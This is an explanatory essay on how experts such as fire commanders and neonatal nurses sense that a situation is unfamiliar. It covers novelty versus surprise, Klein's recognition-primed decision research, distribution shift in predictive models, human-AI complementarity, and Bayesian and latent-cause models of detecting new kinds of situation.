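# How people recognise unfamiliar situations, and how that judgement combines with AI in decisions

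## What it means for a situation to be unfamiliar

A situation is unfamiliar when none of the patterns a person or machine has learned fits it well enough to guide action. People with long experience of a job often sense this before they can say why. A nurse may stop beside an incubator, or a fire captain may decide that a house is dangerous, and only later, if ever, be able to explain the reason. Psychologists study where this sense comes from and how often it is right. Computer scientists study the related problem of how to tell when an input lies outside what a program has learned. Both kinds of research apply when a person and a program decide together, as when a doctor reads a scan with diagnostic software, because someone has to decide whose answer to follow in an unusual case.

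### Novelty and surprise

Surprise is different from novelty. A factory worker who hears the fire alarm tested every Monday at noon knows the sound well, but is still startled when it goes off at three in the morning, because they expected silence. The same worker can walk through the main station of a foreign city without being startled by any of the new faces, because they expected to see strangers there.

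Novelty is how little something resembles what a person or machine has met before. Surprise is how far something departs from what they expected at that moment, whether or not they have met it before. A familiar alarm that goes off unexpectedly at three is surprising but not novel, while strangers' faces in a station are novel but not surprising. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, distinguish the two by the processes they require. To detect novelty, a brain or a program has to check something against memory and find no good match. To detect surprise, it needs a prediction to compare with what happens, but it doesn't need to search memory. They think researchers often confuse the two. In one standard laboratory test, people listen to a series of plain tones interrupted by an occasional odd sound, such as a cow's moo, and researchers describe the brain's reaction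 as a response to "novelty". Barto and colleagues would call it surprise, because the listeners have all heard a cow before.

They also suspect that novelty may never come without surprise, because if a mind is always predicting something, it cannot have predicted a thing it has never met. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which someone who knows that the fridge is going away for repair finds the kitchen without it novel but not surprising. The disagreement is about how specific an expectation has to be. If a prediction can be as loose as "some face I don't know", any new face satisfies it.

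An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that novelty guides people's search while surprise speeds up their learning. Twelve people clicked through a maze of ten pictures, with four buttons under each, looking for an eleventh picture that ended the round. The first round took them 118 clicks on average, where random clicking would have taken about 10,000. A model in which people head for the pictures they have seen least explained this search better than the alternatives did. After five rounds, the researchers secretly swapped two of the pictures, which were familiar by then but now in the wrong place. People adjusted quickly, and in the fitted model this was because surprise sped up their learning. The sample was small, and the conclusion depends on which model best fits the clicks.

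Novelty comes in degrees, and most new things are familiar features in a new arrangement. Barto and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's point that an adult almost never meets anything entirely new. Even a nonsense drawing consists of lines and curves, and a man taller than any seen before still fits on the familiar scale of height.

A situation can be new or surprising without being unfamiliar in the sense that matters for decisions. The worker in the foreign station still knows how to walk through a crowd, and the worker who hears the alarm at three still knows where the exit is. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen treated a situation as unfamiliar when a person has no know-how or rules for it from earlier encounters. Instead of following a trained routine or applying a stored rule, the person then has to set an explicit goal and reason from a mental picture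 of how the system works.

He illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators were familiar with the gauges, but one of them told Congress that the instruments gave indications for the failures the designers had anticipated and could lead to wrong inferences outside those bounds. He had taken a high reading to mean that there was too much water in the system, when the reactor was losing water. Another operator described the crew as still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

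### Noticing and diagnosing

Sensing that something is wrong is different from knowing what is wrong, and may come well before it. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) uses its title term for the moment when people first become concerned that events are taking a bad turn. In one case, an experienced nurse was training a newcomer in a newborn intensive care unit. Near the end of a shift, she walked past an incubator and noticed that the baby's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. Only after that did she look at the chart, which showed an unstable temperature, and see that a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. She fetched the doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trainee had the same signs in front of her and had noticed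 the temperature dropping, but had responded by turning up the heat in the incubator.

A naval exercise went wrong at the other stage, when a cruiser's crew misjudged what they were looking at, though radar had made it easy to notice. They were expecting a raid by about 40 aircraft. When they picked up six some 250 miles out, they took them for the front of the raid and sent aircraft to intercept. The six were a feint, and the main force of over 30 came in from another bearing, too late for the ship to meet it at a safe distance.

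Both stories come from interviews after the event, when people may remember it as neater than it was, and Klein and colleagues treat such accounts only as a source of hypotheses. The distinction still matters in practice, because someone who can say only "this one looks off" has given a colleague a reason to look again, and that warning is lost if people must offer a diagnosis before anyone will listen.

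### Intuition as recognition, and a puzzle

The nurse's case comes from a study of how nurses spot infected babies, sometimes before the blood tests turn positive. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses could not at first describe how they did it. They had hunches, which are judgements a person holds without being able to state the cues behind them. Interviewers took the nurses back through particular incidents and identified a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. Hunches are also quite ordinary. *We know more than we can tell* gives the example of "I could not agree to you", which any native English speaker hears as wrong, often without being able to name the rule it breaks.

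The standard explanation of hunches comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition" in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992). A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. People recognise a friend in the same way. They don't know which features they relied on, and they couldn't describe the face well enough for somebody else to pick the friend out.

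Simon put the idea in a form that a computer can run. He described the expert's memory as a large store of if-then rules, each of which triggers an action when the situation meets its condition. A doctor might have one rule that links a set of symptoms to a diagnosis and another that links the diagnosis to a treatment. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master stores 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. These patterns let a master play many weaker opponents at once, hardly calculating ahead, and play only a little worse than in a tournament.

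Simon's definition of intuition as recognition works well when the expert knows what is going on, but it less easily explains the feeling that something is new. In an unfamiliar situation, by definition, no stored pattern fits well enough, so no rule fires and nothing comes to mind. This alone doesn't warn the expert, just as a person who passes a stranger in the street recognises nobody and feels no alarm. Yet Kahneman and Klein, who both endorse Simon's definition, also count the ability to recognise that a situation is anomalous among the signs of real expertise.

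Part of the puzzle disappears because many celebrated hunches concern things the expert has met before. The experienced nurse reacted to a baby who looked like other babies with sepsis. She had a matching pattern, and a nurse in her position may lack only the words for it. In other cases even the expert has no matching pattern, so something other than a match has to alert them. They might take the situation for a known kind, expect certain things to follow, and notice that those things don't happen. They might also have some sense of how good the best match is. Simon's scheme allows a rule whose condition is "this does not fit", but some other process has to detect the misfit before the rule can apply.

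### How a model learns, and what distribution shift does to it

A predictive model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a guess about something unknown, such as whether a patient has an infection. It may be a formula with three terms or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Either way, the developers start from past cases whose outcomes they know. For a neural network, the computer makes a guess on each case, compares it with the outcome, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the guesses on the past cases are good. The developers then stop adjusting the numbers and use the model on cases whose outcomes are not yet known.

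This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is now applied to. For example, Kahneman and Klein note that a few of the cues the nurses in the newborn unit relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model that had learned only from adult patients would classify some signs of illness in newborns as signs of health.

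Simon's store of rules does nothing when no condition fits, and the crew at Three Mile Island knew that they were still looking for a procedure. An ordinary classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories), however, produces an answer for any numbers it is given. Barto and colleagues point out that this answer is unreliable for inputs unlike the training examples, and that detecting such inputs is a separate problem that needs its own method.

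### The broken leg and the hope of complementarity

Distribution shift can affect a whole hospital ward at once, but a formula can also fail in a single case. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in the 1950s. A formula uses general facts about a man to predict that he will very likely go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knew this would drop the prediction.

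Meehl thought that formulas based on group figures were usually the best guide available for judging an individual. Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, had objected in the 1940s to the practice of reasoning from groups to individuals. Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl made an exception for cases like the broken leg, where somebody knows a fact that plainly settles the matter.

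The formula doesn't account for the broken leg because its builders had little reason to record something so rare. Even if they had recorded it, they would have had too few examples to learn from. The observer doesn't need such data, since ordinary knowledge of broken legs is enough. A broken-leg case is therefore one in which a person can see that a fact outside the model makes its prediction wrong. The case is familiar to the observer even though the formula doesn't cover it. If it were unfamiliar to the observer too, the example would give no reason to prefer their guess. A present-day language model would also drop the prediction if told about the leg, so the observer's advantage here is mostly that they know about it.

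Much of the work on joint decisions rests on the hope that this example generalises. The model would handle the ordinary run of cases, a person would notice the odd one and step in, and the pair would do better than either could alone. Complementarity is the name for that result: a person and a model together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a comparison of errors on a set of cases with known answers:

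$$L_{HAI} < \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\}$$

Here $L_H$ is the error of the person alone, $L_{AI}$ the error of the model alone, and $L_{HAI}$ the error of the two together. Suppose the model gets 20 cases in 100 wrong and the person gets 30 wrong. The pair then has to get fewer than 20 wrong to do better than either alone. A pair that gets 25 wrong has improved on the person but is still worse than the model alone.

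This is a relative standard, so two poor judges can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Nobody can compute it until the true answers are known, so it doesn't help a doctor who has to decide now whether to follow the model. Ferrario and colleagues add that current definitions don't specify how well a pair's advantage should hold up under distribution shift, which is just where the broken leg example suggests the person should be useful.

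The hope is also hard to fulfil, because people have to notice the unusual cases, be right more often than the model when they step in, and leave the other cases alone. Someone who keeps seeing exceptions where there are none can easily do more harm by overriding the model in those cases than good by catching the real exceptions.

### Two research traditions

Psychologists have studied this question in two ways. One is naturalistic decision making, a field that Gary Klein helped to found, which studies skilled people such as fire commanders, nurses and naval officers where they work. Its researchers ask them about difficult incidents, try to work out which cues they used, and tend to be impressed by their judgement.

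Researchers in the heuristics and biases tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky study errors of judgement, mostly in controlled experiments, and often compare an expert's judgement with a formula's. Their scepticism goes back to Meehl's 1954 review of about twenty studies, in which simple formulas nearly always predicted better than clinicians. Kahneman read the review in 1955, while he was assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. He was very confident in his assessments, but later training results showed that their accuracy was negligible.

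The two camps disagree partly because they measure experts against different standards. Field researchers compare a professional with the best people in the same line of work, often as identified by colleagues. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare the professional with the best prediction that the available information allows, which is a much harder test. An experienced clinician can do better than every novice on the ward and still do worse than a simple formula. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they found that they mostly agreed, including on when a hunch deserves trust. The surroundings must be regular enough to learn from, and the person must have had enough practice in them.

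## How experts notice that something does not fit

Klein's confidence in experienced people goes back to a study of firefighters. In 1984, the US Army Research Institute invited proposals on how people make life-and-death decisions under time pressure, and Klein's research company won funding to interview fire officers. In *Insight*, Klein (2011) recalls a practice interview with an officer who had commanded crews for 12 years and couldn't think of a single decision he had made. The officer told Klein that he just followed procedures. When Klein asked to see the manual, the officer said that nobody had written the procedures down.

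### The fireground study

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) reported the full study in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. They interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average and at least 12 each. The officers described 32 difficult or unusual incidents, nearly all of them fires. Most had happened in the year before the interviews, though a few were more than five years old.

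Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then worked out a timeline and went back over it, asking what the officer could see and hear at each point, what the aim was, what else the officer might have done, and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. They avoided simply asking why the officer had acted, because that question invites people to speculate about their own motives. This technique became known as the critical decision method, and researchers have since used it with nurses, weather forecasters and naval officers.

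The researchers found 156 points at which an officer could have taken a different course. In 127 of them (81%), the officer recognised the situation as a typical case of something familiar and acted on that. In 18 (under 12%), the officer compared options. In the remaining 11, the officer met something unfamiliar and had to invent a course of action. The officers estimated that they made 78% of the choices in less than a minute, not counting the time they spent sizing up the scene. They usually considered just one option. The researchers had expected officers under such pressure to compare only two, and had thought this a radical guess.

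Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single disaster at an oil pumping station, where a tank ruptured in midwinter and produced a wall of flame over 50 feet high. The six small-town fire companies that responded had never seen a fire like it. They argued over options for two days, took the third day off to plan, and contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who knew fires of that size. Their commander said, "Our heads were like stone." The officers had decades of experience but no pattern to apply, and they deliberated as beginners do.

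The 81% figure depends heavily on what counts as a decision. Many officers saw no alternative to what they did, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one that a novice might foolishly consider. Later studies looked at harder choices and found that a smaller share were made by recognition. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, give 58% for experienced fire commanders and 46% for nov
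ice ones, counting only non-routine decisions. The share was 60% for design engineers, who were under no time pressure, and 42% for trainee tank platoon leaders in their first ten days. These studies counted any sign of contrasting two options as comparison, which would have lowered the shares. Even so, recognition looks like a common way of deciding rather than the near-universal one the first study suggests, and the gap between experts and novices is fairly modest.

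### The recognition-primed decision model

The recognition-primed decision model came out of these interviews. In this model, a person recognises a situation as typical and mentally tests the first action that comes to mind, instead of listing and comparing options.

One of the incidents shows the steps. A commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building after a report of a fire in the basement. He saw no smoke at the front, but at the side he found flames climbing the laundry chute. From these cues he recognised a vertical shaft fire that had only just started. According to Klein and colleagues, recognition of this kind brings four things with it:

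- a goal, which here was to put the fire out before it spread
- the cues to watch, above all how far the fire had climbed
- expectations, in this case that the crew could get above the fire in time
- a typical action, which was to send hoses to the first and second floors.

The crew went in and reported that the fire was already above the second floor. Back at the front of the building, the commander now saw smoke from under the eaves. He pictured the fire reaching the top of the chute and pushing smoke along the fourth-floor corridor. He realised he was no longer dealing with a shaft fire, so he stopped trying to put it out, called for more crews and began a search for residents. The front stairs, which had hardly mattered until then, became the main escape route. Everyone got out, although the building was gutted.

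In the model, a failed expectation is a sign that a person may have misread the situation, and it prompts them to look again. Klein points out that people can be surprised only because their reading of events has led them to expect something else. This helps explain how an expert can notice a misfit when no stored pattern matches, since they can be reacting to surprise rather than novelty. Surprise still requires an initial pattern, which the crews at the pumping station didn't have, though they could easily tell that the situation was beyond them.

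After recognising a situation, people who have a little time imagine carrying out an action before they take it. If they foresee trouble, they change the action, and if they can't fix it, they drop it and try the next one. In another incident in the fireground study, a woman had jumped from a motorway bridge and landed on the supports of a road sign, where she lay face down and barely conscious. The commander considered several ways to secure her in less than a minute. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens at the front, but saw that turning her over would endanger both her and his crew. He imagined fastening it from behind and saw that it would strain her back. A second kind of strap raised the same problems. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind, and he could imagine this working.

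It didn't work in practice. Those belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew just below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools, so the idea hadn't occurred to him. People can use mental simulation to reject a bad plan, but only for faults they think to imagine, and they can't test a good plan that never comes to mind.

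### The captain who ordered his crew out

Officers acted on a mismatch rather than a match in only three of the 156 decisions in the fireground study, so it offers plenty of evidence on recognition but little on how people notice a misfit. In the best known of the three, an officer ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor fell in. In the original report he is a captain recalling an event from ten years earlier, although popular versions make him a lieutenant.

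He was in charge of the ground floor of a two-and-a-half-storey house that showed smoke but no flames from outside. His crew broke down the front door, went through the living room and saw flames flaring up now and then in an adjoining room. He took this for the source of the fire. In an ordinary house fire, water on the source beats back the flames and cools the room, and he seems to have expected the same here.

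A fire crew sprayed water on the flames in a room, but more kept coming up from the same spot. The room stayed unusually hot however much they sprayed. The captain, who habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open, could also hear that the fire was making little noise. "There was something wrong," he told interviewers, but at the time he had no idea what. He told his men to leave, and the floor collapsed very soon afterwards. The real fire was in the basement, where the water had never reached it. Its location also explained why the room was both hot and quiet.

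The combination of these cues was odd, because heat, noise and the effect of water went together in the fires the captain knew. None of the cues would have been alarming alone, since a burning house is hot and quiet is hardly a sign of danger. The captain put his decision down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that the mismatch itself was the cue. Their interpretation fits the facts he gave them, but he did not report this himself.

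The report also contains two slightly different versions of the story. In the short version, the crew got out and the floor collapsed within a minute. In the detailed version, the captain was still inside when the floor collapsed. His men had said that a colleague was missing, and he stayed to look for the man, although he had sent him out for a break himself. The captain escaped through a window. The cues are much the same in both versions, but the shorter one is a simpler example of intuition.

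Some expectations are more specific than the captain's. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for the smoke to turn whitish, which should take 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. He could say exactly what had failed to happen because he knew what change to expect and when. The captain only felt that the fire wasn't reacting normally. Klein would attribute that feeling to tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people can use but can't put into words.

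### What the nurse saw and the trainee missed

The captain noticed that something did not fit but had no alternative explanation. The experienced nurse who realised that a baby was developing sepsis already had one in mind, and Klein and colleagues think this is why she saw the problem and her trainee did not.

The trainee had seen the baby's temperature fall at four readings in a row, but thought it meant only that he was cold. When the older nurse asked how the baby was doing, the trainee said he seemed rather sleepy. The older nurse considered the temperature and the sleepiness together with the other signs and concluded that the baby was ill.

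In Klein and colleagues' view, the trainee lacked an understanding of sepsis that would have made the skin worth looking at. They doubt that the older nurse simply had better eyesight, because the trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin if asked. The older nurse understood sepsis well enough that, on this view, noticing the skin and suspecting an illness were a single act. Her suspicion then led her to check the temperature chart, where she saw a significance in the readings that the trainee had missed.

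She was also looking for trouble. She had seen enough babies deteriorate to scan the ward for early signs, while the trainee was recording measurements. In half of the newborn-unit incidents that the researchers reviewed, the nurse was already watching for trouble in this way. A person who is always looking for trouble will sometimes find it where there is none, and we can't tell from the stories how often that happened.

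The account of the baby also comes only from the older nurse, who was annoyed with the trainee, so it may misrepresent what the trainee saw or thought. The cues have better support. Kahneman and Klein report that the researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and used them to teach newcomers the early signs of sepsis.

### Do small discrepancies add up to an alarm?

In a model Cowan proposed in 1986, gaps between what a person observes and what they want build up, unnoticed at first, until they pass a threshold. The person then notices them and decides whether they are a problem. Cowan didn't base the model on observed cases, so Klein and colleagues compared it with incidents from the field. They went back over a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews and added eight new interviews with forest firefighters and surgeons.

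They first disagree with Cowan about which gap matters. They think it is the gap between what people observe and what they expect. Nobody wants a house to be on fire, but the captain was alarmed only because the fire didn't behave as he expected. When people expect to hear something, silence can also be evidence. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser heard that Iraq had fired a missile in his direction. None of the other ships nearby mentioned it, although all of them should have detected it and raised the alarm. He kept his defences ready but correctly decided that the report was probably false.

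Their second objection is that people have to recognise a discrepancy before they can add it to others. The trainee had four falling temperature readings but didn't suspect illness, because she took each one as a sign that the baby was cold. Klein and colleagues argue that detecting a problem often means reframing the situation, so that facts a person already has become signs of something else.

They acknowledge that this is circular, because a person has to suspect a problem to see the significance of the clues, but needs the clues to suspect the problem. They answer that in subtle cases, suspecting the problem and seeing the significance of the clues happen together and may be the same mental act. That seems to match how people describe the experience, but it doesn't explain what triggers the act. It would also be hard to test by interview, because people looking back can't easily say which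 came first.

Cowan's account does fit part of another case that Klein and colleagues describe. A nurse saw fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby and told her charge nurse that she thought they were seizures. The doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger and more frequent, and the baby's oxygen level dropped with each one. By the third night she had persuaded a doctor to order tests, which showed a severe bleed. The nurse suspected seizures before most of this evidence had come in, but it took an accumulation of evidence to convince anyone else.

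The review can't show how often people detect problems in one way or the other. Klein and colleagues did not try to count, and they mostly chose incidents with subtle cues because those are the hardest to explain. A sample chosen that way will contain few cases in which discrepancies piled up until they were obvious. The review does establish that a theory of detection needs to explain how a fact comes to count as a discrepancy, which Cowan's model takes for granted.

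### Keeping, repairing and replacing a frame

In Klein and colleagues' data/frame model, a frame is a person's current explanation of a situation, which they use to judge what is going on, what to expect and what counts as a cue. The facts a person has suggest a frame, and the frame then determines which further facts they look for and how they interpret them. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes six things people do with frames: look for one when they have none, extend one to take in new facts, question it, defend it by explaining away facts that don't fit, compare it with a rival, or replace it.

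Experts notice that something is wrong during the questioning stage. Sometimes a single fact makes the frame untenable. In the naval exercise, for example, the cruiser's crew had to accept that they had chased a feint when the main raid appeared. More often the misfit is small enough to explain away, and doing so may be right.

A nurse in one of the incidents that Klein and colleagues reviewed was looking after an unusually large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky. She thought the baby had low blood sugar, a common problem in big babies. A test strip gave a reading between 45 and 90, and only a reading under 45 would have been critical. She repeated the test several times and doubted the result each time. She wondered whether the strips were faulty or she had rinsed the blood off with hot water instead of cold. Finally she asked a laboratory worker who happened to be on the unit to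 run a proper test, which gave a very low reading of 25.

The nurse had defended her explanation against repeated contrary evidence, and she was right. Operators in nuclear plants and steel mills have been wrong when they did much the same. Their explanation was correct or at least plausible at the start, and they explained away later signs that the situation had changed. Often the person who saw what was happening had just come in and had no stake in the original explanation. Experience may make this error more likely, because experts have more ways to explain away a fact that doesn't fit. The nurse's reasoning wasn't obviously better than the operators', but she asked for a test that could have proved her wrong.

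On Cowan's account, each new discrepancy brings a person closer to the alarm. Klein and colleagues expect early discrepancies to do the opposite in some cases, because a person who has explained away several small ones is more committed to the frame and may keep it until it suddenly collapses. They predict that a decisive piece of evidence will have less effect on someone who has already met a string of minor anomalies than on someone who has not. They offered this prediction as an idea for an experiment, not as a result.

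To observe how people make sense of events, Sieck and colleagues gave twelve US Army specialists, six experts and six novices, a series of short reports from peacekeeping operations in Bosnia and asked them to comment on each one as they read it. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak that spread when people moved to another camp. Both experts and novices searched for connections, even among irrelevant reports. In a later experiment with different scenarios, experts were much more likely than novices to ask good questions about evidence that didn't fit. The groups were small, but the method avoids hindsight because the participants didn't know how events would turn out.

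### The trouble with stories told afterwards

Most of the other evidence comes from people recalling incidents that they or the researchers found interesting, which leaves it open to two objections. The first is that people are often unaware of what influenced their thinking, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 from laboratory studies. Klein and colleagues reply that they asked officers what they had seen and heard at particular moments, not to explain their motives. They also tried first to get the officers to describe weighing up options, but the officers insisted that they hadn't, so it is unlikely that the officers were just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

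An officer could still have compared options without being aware of it. In the 1993 book, Klein answers that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof lies with those who believe it is. This is reasonable, but an officer's sincere report that only one option came to mind is evidence about what they were aware of and doesn't establish how the mind produced that option.

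The second objection is about which incidents get collected. Choosing difficult incidents strengthens the evidence that experts rarely compare options, because hard cases ought to produce more deliberation than easy ones. But it weakens the evidence that experts sense when something is wrong, because people remember the evacuation that came just before a collapse. If a captain pulls his crew out of a house and the floor then holds, he may well have let the house burn unnecessarily, but no one would collect his story.

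Klein and colleagues accept much of this. They present the fireground interviews, like the incidents in *Problem detection*, as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model. Such interviews can reveal cues that experts use but researchers might never have thought to ask about, such as the whiteness of smoke or the colour of a baby's skin. But measuring how often hunches are right requires recording them before the outcome is known, including those that turn out to be wrong.

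## How a mind can work out that a situation is new

The fire captain sensed that something was wrong in the house before he had another explanation for what he saw. Interviews can't reveal how his brain did this. Researchers have instead written mathematical models of how a mind might do it, and tested some of them on ordinary people in laboratories.

The models use three signals. Weak familiarity means that a person has little in memory that resembles the current situation. Prediction error is the gap between what a person expected and what happened, as when the captain's crew sprayed the flames and the room stayed hot. Poor fit means that no explanation the person knows would make the facts likely. A room that is both hot and quiet fits badly with an ordinary house fire, and no other kind of fire came to the captain's mind.

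Poor fit comes closest to what makes a situation unfamiliar. Being new is not enough, because people know how to deal with many new things, such as strangers' faces. A large prediction error is not enough either, because it may just mean that a person has mistaken one familiar situation for another. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* describes a model in which a large error makes the current explanation improbable and so raises the odds of a different one, which may well be an old one.

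### Measures of novelty and surprise

The simplest way to measure novelty is to count past encounters. In their maze experiment, Xu and colleagues defined the novelty of a picture $s$ after a person had seen $t$ pictures as

$$N_t(s) = -\log \frac{C_t(s) + 1}{t + 11}$$

where $C_t(s)$ is the number of times the person had come across that picture and 11 is the number of different pictures in the maze. A picture that has turned up five times in 500 is more novel on this measure than one that has turned up five times in five.

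Surprise depends on a prediction. The usual measure is Shannon surprise, named after the founder of information theory:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability the person gave the event beforehand, averaged over all the explanations they had in mind. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of one in 1,000 carries about 10 bits.

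Improbable events happen all the time without anything being wrong. If a lottery draws six numbers out of 49, any particular result has a chance of about one in 14 million, or 24 bits of surprise, yet nobody looks at the winning numbers and concludes that the lottery has changed. Bayesian surprise, a measure that Itti and Baldi introduced, deals with this by asking how far an event changes a person's beliefs. In the form that *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) uses, it is

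$$B(x) = \sum_h P(h) \log_2 \frac{P(h)}{P(h \mid x)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the person's belief in explanation $h$ before the event (the prior) and $P(h \mid x)$ is their belief after it (the posterior). The winning numbers leave beliefs about the lottery where they were, so their Bayesian surprise is about zero. Some researchers describe Shannon surprise as puzzlement and Bayesian surprise as enlightenment.

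Xu and colleagues used another measure, the Bayes factor surprise. It is the probability of an event if the world had just changed and old expectations no longer applied, divided by its probability under those expectations. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) shows that this measure behaves like the difference between two Shannon surprises. An event scores highly only if a change in the world would explain it better than the old expectations do. A lottery result does not score highly, because a change would not make that result more likely.

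The maze experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much novelty and surprise each matter. During the first search, a model based on seeking out rarely seen pictures predicted 51% of people's clicks, compared with 46% for the best model based on seeking out uncertain outcomes and 25% for guessing. In the fitted model, people learned more than eight times as fast from a highly surprising event, such as coming across one of the swapped pictures, as from an expected one. In the same model, people chose mostly by habit and used their mental map of the maze mainly to notice when the map was wrong.

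The finding about novelty came from only 12 participants, so it needed repeating. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) again found that seeking novelty explained most people's searching better than seeking surprise or information did.

### Room for a kind never met before

To detect that its known explanations fit poorly, a mind needs an alternative to compare them with. According to the theory of latent-cause inference, the mind sorts experiences into kinds, each with its own hidden (latent) cause. The alternative is that the present experience belongs to a new kind, and the mind always allows some chance of this.

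Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, used the theory to explain an odd result with rats. Experimenters taught rats in one box that a shock followed a tone. They then played the tone without the shock in a different box until the rats stopped reacting to it. Back in the first box, the rats feared the tone again, so they had not unlearned the danger. Gershman and colleagues proposed that the rats had treated the second box as a new kind of situation and learned about it separately.

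Before looking at the details of a case, the model assigns these probabilities:

$$P(\text{new kind}) = \frac{a}{n+a} \qquad\qquad P(\text{known kind } k) = \frac{n_k}{n+a}$$

Here $n$ is the number of past cases, $n_k$ is the number that belonged to kind $k$, and $a$ sets how readily the mind expects new kinds. Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, after an imagined restaurant with infinitely many tables, where arriving customers tend to join the fullest tables but sometimes start a new one.

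Suppose a person has met 99 cases, all of one kind, and $a$ is 1. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is then 1 in 100. Now the person observes a cue that has a probability of 0.001 in the known kind and 0.1 in a new kind. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{new} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.50$$

One cue raises the person's estimate from 1% to about 50%, and a second independent cue of the same strength raises it to about 99%.

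The person can get the figure of 0.1 without knowing anything about the new kind. In Gershman and colleagues' model, all possible observations start out equally likely under a new kind, so if a gauge has ten possible readings, each gets a probability of 0.1. This vague prediction does worse than a good specific one but better than a specific one that is badly wrong. This partly solves the puzzle that Simon's account of intuition left open, because a person can detect an unfamiliar situation without a stored pattern for it, as long as the patterns they do have predict it badly.

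A novice who has also met 99 cases, but has only a vague idea of what to expect from them, might give the cue a probability of 0.05 if the case is of the known kind. The first cue then raises the novice's probability that the case is new from 1% to only 2%. The table compares the two and adds an expert with a much longer career.

| Person | Probability of the cue in the known kind | Belief in a new kind before any cue | After one cue | After two cues |
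|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 99 past cases | 0.001 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Novice, 99 past cases | 0.05 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Expert, 9,999 past cases | 0.001 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

The novice would need seven such cues to get past 50%. The first cue surprises the novice, with about 4 bits of Shannon surprise compared with the expert's 9. But it hardly changes the novice's beliefs. Its Bayesian surprise is 0.004 bits for the novice, compared with 0.9 for the expert.

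If minds work roughly like this, expertise helps people notice new situations by narrowing what they expect. A commander who knows that smoke should whiten within a minute can tell that something is unusual when it stays dark, whereas someone who thinks smoke might do anything has no reason to be surprised. The expert doesn't need better eyesight or past experience of that kind of situation.

Narrow expectations also have to be accurate. If the cue appears in one routine case in 20, an expert who believes it appears in one in 1,000 will suspect something new each time and will usually be wrong. The cues must be independent too. Two thermometers in the same room provide little more evidence than one, and a person who counts them as two separate pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

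The last row of the table shows experience having the opposite effect. Someone who has met 9,999 cases of the same kind has good reason to doubt that the next will be different, so after the first cue they put the chance that it is different at only 1%. In this model, a long career sharpens a person's expectations but also makes the person slower to believe that something is new. Which effect is larger depends on how much the expectations have sharpened.

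### Testing the theory on people

Mirea, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *The Ubiquity of Time in Latent-cause Inference*, tested this kind of inference. They showed 972 people drawings of "microbes" that differed in the number and length of their spikes, and asked them to assign each one to a strain they had already named or to a new one. Each block of about 70 drawings contained four strains, but nobody told the participants how many to expect, and they got no feedback in the main part of the task.

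People typically marked 12 of 18 new strains as new. They did so 83% of the time for the first new strain in a block, 66% for the second and 50% for the third. New strains kept arriving at much the same rate, so people had no good reason to become more reluctant to mark them as new. But the prior $a/(n+a)$ predicts this decline, because $n$ keeps growing. Part of the drop may also have occurred because people could confuse later strains with more existing ones.

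The basic formula ignores when past cases occurred, but people in the experiment strongly favoured the strain they had seen most recently. Mirea and colleagues compared four models, and the one that ignored time was the best fit for only one of 972 participants. The best model overall gives the most recent strain a fixed chance of continuing and divides the remaining probability using the basic formula, but it was the best fit for only about half of the participants.

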